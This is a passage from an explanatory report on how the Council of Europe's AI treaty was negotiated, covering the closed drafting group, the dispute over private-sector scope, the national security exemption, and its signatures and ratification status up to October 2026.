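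The treaty binds only states and the EU, so it seems reasonable that they should write it. Schneider told the plenary that involving outside groups was part of the Council of Europe's practice, but did not mean opening "every single step and discussion" to everyone. He added that civil society, academics and industry had already helped the CAHAI with its preparatory work, and that their contributions had been used in the first draft.

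This is a better answer to the request for seats than to the request to observe, because a campaigner who silently observes does not take a decision away from any government. The CAHAI's openness did not make up for the later exclusion, because the negotiations began only after the CAHAI's work had ended.

Earlier Council of Europe conventions offered different precedents. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that the CAI had followed the example of the Budapest Convention, which mainly concerned police co-operation. They thought a better model was the revision of the data protection convention, a treaty about rights, where civil society had been "welcome at the table". The comparison is fair, but Hickok and Rotenberg were not neutral, since they lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy,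 one of the six organisations that had complained.

The claim about frankness is better supported. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks of information and national positions had complicated the talks. A delegate may not offer a tentative concession if they expect the press to report it. But the six organisations were already in the plenary under the committee's rules, and the CAI could have let them observe on condition of confidentiality, though there is no sign that it considered this.

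Officials also told Hoxtell that a states-only group would be faster. The gain in speed was probably modest, because the group was still large, with 46 member states, the EU and at least six other governments entitled to attend, and the committee still had to hold plenary discussions before and after the group met.

The last argument, about the American signature, comes from Euractiv's sources and does not appear in Schneider's recorded replies, but it fits what officials said elsewhere. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe had told the September meeting that there was a rare "window of opportunity" to set standards with global reach, and that undemocratic states might otherwise set them. A treaty without the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, would have had much less reach.

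No published account shows that the United States would have left the negotiations if observers had been allowed to watch. Excluding them also had a definite drawback, while the benefit was uncertain because a US signature would not guarantee ratification. The United States signed the treaty in 2024.

### An "inclusive consultation process"

The mandate instructed the CAI to base its work on "an inclusive consultation process", including with international partners, "to ensure a global view of the subject". It also instructed the CAI, where relevant, to strengthen civil society's "meaningful participation" in its work. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes thought closed drafting conflicted with these terms.

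They overstated their case on the first instruction. Consulting people does not require letting them draft, and the "global view" was a reason to give countries such as Japan and Mexico a larger part. The decision is harder to reconcile with the instruction on civil society, which refers to participation and not merely consultation.

Much therefore depended on how well the CAI consulted those it had left out. Schneider proposed, and the committee endorsed, a cycle for each round of drafting:

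1. The plenary would meet before the drafting group, and anyone present could comment or propose wording.
2. The drafting group would then work on the text.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary would receive the new draft and the reasons for the changes.
4. They could comment again in writing and at the next plenary.

This was a real opportunity to influence the text, and better than the outright exclusion some headlines suggested. The committee also kept admitting new observers, two in September and four in January, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

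People involved told Hoxtell that, in practice, the timetable left little time to study the drafts. Documents from the drafting group were classified, so an organisation representing hundreds of others could not easily consult its members. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noted them.

Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure the treaty's requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with additions to the explanatory report. Government officials confirmed that civil society's arguments had influenced their positions.

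Companies were also outside the drafting group, but they had less reason to object. They concluded early on that the treaty would impose few new duties on them directly, and far fewer of their representatives attended meetings after the CAI released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

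## From the first draft to adoption, signature and ratification

The treaty went through four drafts between June 2022 and December 2023 before the CAI settled the final text in March 2024. The first draft applied equally to governments and private companies. The treaty that ministers adopted lets each state decide how to deal with companies and does not require any state to apply it to national security.

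### From the zero draft to the first reading

Schneider's zero draft of 30 June 2022, which the Council of Europe marked "restricted", was much stricter than the final treaty. It covered AI systems from design to decommissioning, treated public bodies and private companies alike, and excluded only national defence. It also banned three kinds of practice:

- public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions;
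- social scoring that decides access to essential services and treats people unfairly;
- any other use by public authorities that is incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

The CAHAI had asked only for "particular attention" to the first two.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, dropped the bans and required states only to make it possible for their authorities to impose a ban or moratorium. It still treated public and private actors the same way.

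The committee held three more plenaries between February and June, and the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed on 7 July. An asterisk marked each provision that Schneider and the secretariat had proposed but the committee had not yet discussed. A year after the zero draft, governments had provisionally agreed on very little of the substance. Only three of the first 22 articles had no asterisk, those on the treaty's purpose, non-discrimination and states' freedom to give wider protection.

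The article on scope was one of those marked with an asterisk. It applied the treaty to AI systems with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no longer specified whose systems it covered.

### Why the November 2023 deadline passed

Largely because of the EU, serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, about half a year before the draft was due. At the September 2022 plenary, the European Commission asked for time to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act, according to Global Partners Digital. People involved told Hoxtell that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the negotiations until they had a mandate, because the AI Act was at a critical stage. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described the EU regulation as "still a moving target" when the treaty talks began.

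Civil society groups disputed the need to wait, arguing in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* that the two texts had different purposes and should "complement rather than copy-paste each other".

The delay was due partly to disagreement over the treaty itself, as well as to the EU's caution. The Commission had its mandate a year before the deadline, and it then negotiated while the AI Act was still going through the EU's legislature. By December 2023, a month after the deadline, the committee had completed a second reading but still had rival versions of the scope article.

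The convention and the AI Act were finished at about the same time. In February, when the AI Act was nearly complete, Schneider told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that the convention was also "close to finalisation". The CAI held its last negotiating plenary from 11 to 14 March 2024, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March. Digital Policy Alert dates the completed treaty text to 15 March.

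### The dispute over scope

The main changes to the scope of the treaty were as follows:

| Text | Private companies | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Same coverage as public bodies | No exemption, but a ground for restricting some individual rights | Excluded |
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Same coverage as public bodies | No express exemption | Excluded |
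| Working draft, July 2023 | Not specified | Exceptions to the principles where existing law allows them | Same as national security |
| Draft after second reading, December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Excluded (proposal) |
| Final text, March 2024 | Each state chooses the means | States need not apply the treaty | Excluded |

According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to regulate only public uses of AI, which its officials saw as the most feasible basis for agreement. They did not want to get ahead of Congress by committing the country to rules for companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility on the private sector.

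The EU at first assumed that the treaty would cover companies. A recital to its negotiating mandate, reproduced by EU Monitor, described both the treaty and the AI Act as laying down rules for systems "provided and used by either public or private entities". But Hoxtell found that the Commission and at least eight EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered wide membership more important than an ambitious text. The concession on companies made little difference within the EU, where the AI Act would bind them anyway, but it mattered more for people in countries with no such law.

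Civil society organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL, warned that a treaty without enforceable rights would be little more than a declaration of principles. They wanted explicit prohibitions, independent oversight and precedence for international human rights law over national discretion. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) agreed with them about companies, having "always considered" that a binding instrument should cover private actors.

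The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on 18 December after the second reading, set out three options:

- **Option A** applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without distinguishing between public and private actors.
- **Option B** applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, states would take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty's aims.
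- **Option C** applied it to everyone in principle, but a separate clause would have let states address risks from private entities "progressively".

The final text follows the structure of Option B and borrows some language from Option C. States must "address risks and impacts" from private actors, and the text no longer includes the word "progressively".

### What Article 3(1) requires

The final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For example, the treaty applies if a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing support, even if the city pays a company to run the system.

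Because a bank that uses AI to decide on loans is acting for itself, the state can choose how to address the risks. It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures", but it must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and may change it later.

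The second method can require little of a state. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) notes that a state need not pass new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. The drafters expected states that chose this method to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved, but set no timetable.

Hoxtell overstates the law in describing the outcome as an exemption for most private-sector activity, since every party is legally bound to address the risks and must report on how it does so. A state also cannot use its choice to weaken its existing human rights obligations. But a government that relied on voluntary commitments by companies might change very little in practice.

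The United States was not the only source of the distinction between public authorities and private actors. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's coverage of the two was affected by its being an international agreement negotiated within the Council of Europe. Human rights treaties place their duties on states, so the treaty had to explain how those duties reach companies. But the zero draft shows that the negotiators could have required states to regulate both in the same way.

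### Three declarations

Three signatories had declared their choice by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

Norway chose the first method when it signed in September 2024. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors without qualification. Once the treaty binds Norway, the bank in the example would be subject to the same principles as the city, though Norway would still have to put them into practice through its own law.

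Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the treaty's language without specifying any measures, so it gives little indication of what a Ukrainian bank would have to do.

The EU also chose the first method, but will apply the principles and obligations "through the implementation of" the AI Act. Its declaration, made on ratification in May 2026, covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Other EU laws may also contribute. The EU is in effect relying on an existing law, as its negotiators had planned.

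The other 18 signatories have made no declaration, and they can wait until they ratify to make one. The United States, which pushed hardest for flexibility, is among them, so it has not had to explain how it would use that flexibility.

### National security and defence

The December draft contained four versions of the national security provision. Under two of them, states would not have had to apply the treaty to AI that protects their "essential" security interests. A third would have preserved each state's ability to take the measures "it determines are necessary". The fourth and narrowest would have let states restrict particular provisions only where the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests.

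The negotiators chose a broad exemption. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, which the text no longer describes as "essential". The December options that exempted states did so "if" they respected international law, whereas the final text does so "with the understanding that" they will. This reads less like a condition, although the Council of Europe's explanatory report states that such activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law.

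Despite the national security exemption, the treaty covers dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, including the investigation of threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. Civil society groups had asked in 2022 for dual-use systems to be covered, so they got part of what they wanted. However, the treaty does not define "national security", which leaves governments considerable room to decide when the exemption applies.

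Defence was less contentious. The final text excludes it in almost the same words as the Council of Europe's Statute. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The other obligations

Within that scope, the main duties on states are:

- to keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations, and to protect elections, courts and public debate from misuse of AI;
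- to implement seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation;
- to make remedies available for human rights violations, including enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority;
- to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system;
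- to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate;
- to set up independent oversight, and to report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all parties to the treaty, within two years of joining.

Most of these duties leave the details to national law. The first two drafts required a right to human review of important AI decisions. Since July 2023, the text has instead referred to "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under the applicable law. Someone refused housing support by an AI system could therefore demand a human decision only if another law provided for it. The explanatory report confirms that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights.

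Other provisions became weaker. Providing supervised testing environments had been a duty, but states are now only "called upon" to do it. The final text omits an article on whistle-blowers that was still listed in December 2023. The zero draft had allowed states to take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if they agreed, but the final text mentions only negotiation and other peaceful means.

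States now only have to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A month before the text was final, ANSA's report of its interview with Schneider had described the organisation as seeking a "global ban" on harmful practices, which would have gone much further.

### How HUDERIA left the treaty

HUDERIA, the CAI's risk assessment method, was originally going to be part of the treaty. The zero draft required states to adopt an assessment method based on a model in an appendix, which contained only a title and the words "Under development". The parties would have reviewed the model regularly and could have changed it by unanimous agreement.

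Schneider removed the appendix in January 2023. The revised draft instead required states to give developers and users of AI "effective guidance" on assessing risks. The final treaty lists what a state's risk measures must do, such as considering how severe and how likely the harm is, but does not prescribe a method. A state can therefore meet its obligations without using HUDERIA.

The separation allowed the CAI to finish the treaty first. In September 2024, six months after completing the text, it discussed the first draft of HUDERIA at its 11th plenary. At that meeting, the committee elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as Chair. He described HUDERIA on the Council of Europe's website as the main focus of the committee's work. He acknowledged that other human rights assessment methods existed, but thought HUDERIA's attention to democracy and the rule of law gave it added value.

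### Adoption and signature

The Parliamentary Assembly had to give its opinion before ministers could adopt the treaty. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* called this difference a potentially significant loophole. The Committee of Ministers still adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May.

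The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Ten parties signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Montenegro followed in November. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania in the first half of 2026.

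The treaty has 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU and five non-member states. No EU country has signed separately, because the EU signed on behalf of all 27. Of the Council's other member states, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

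### One ratification

As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified the treaty, and it was not in force. The European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025 in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Early drafts had required six, including four from member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Unless EU governments join individually, the three will have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

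The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

*Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article updated in August 2025, states that the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. But the Dutch Treaty Database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

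The delay also affects countries that did not help negotiate the treaty. They can join only after it enters into force, and only if the Committee of Ministers invites them and every party consents. Until the treaty is in force, there can be no Conference of the Parties to review how states apply it.

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) succeeded the CAI in 2026, so a permanent type of committee with a wider remit now handles the Council of Europe's work on AI.
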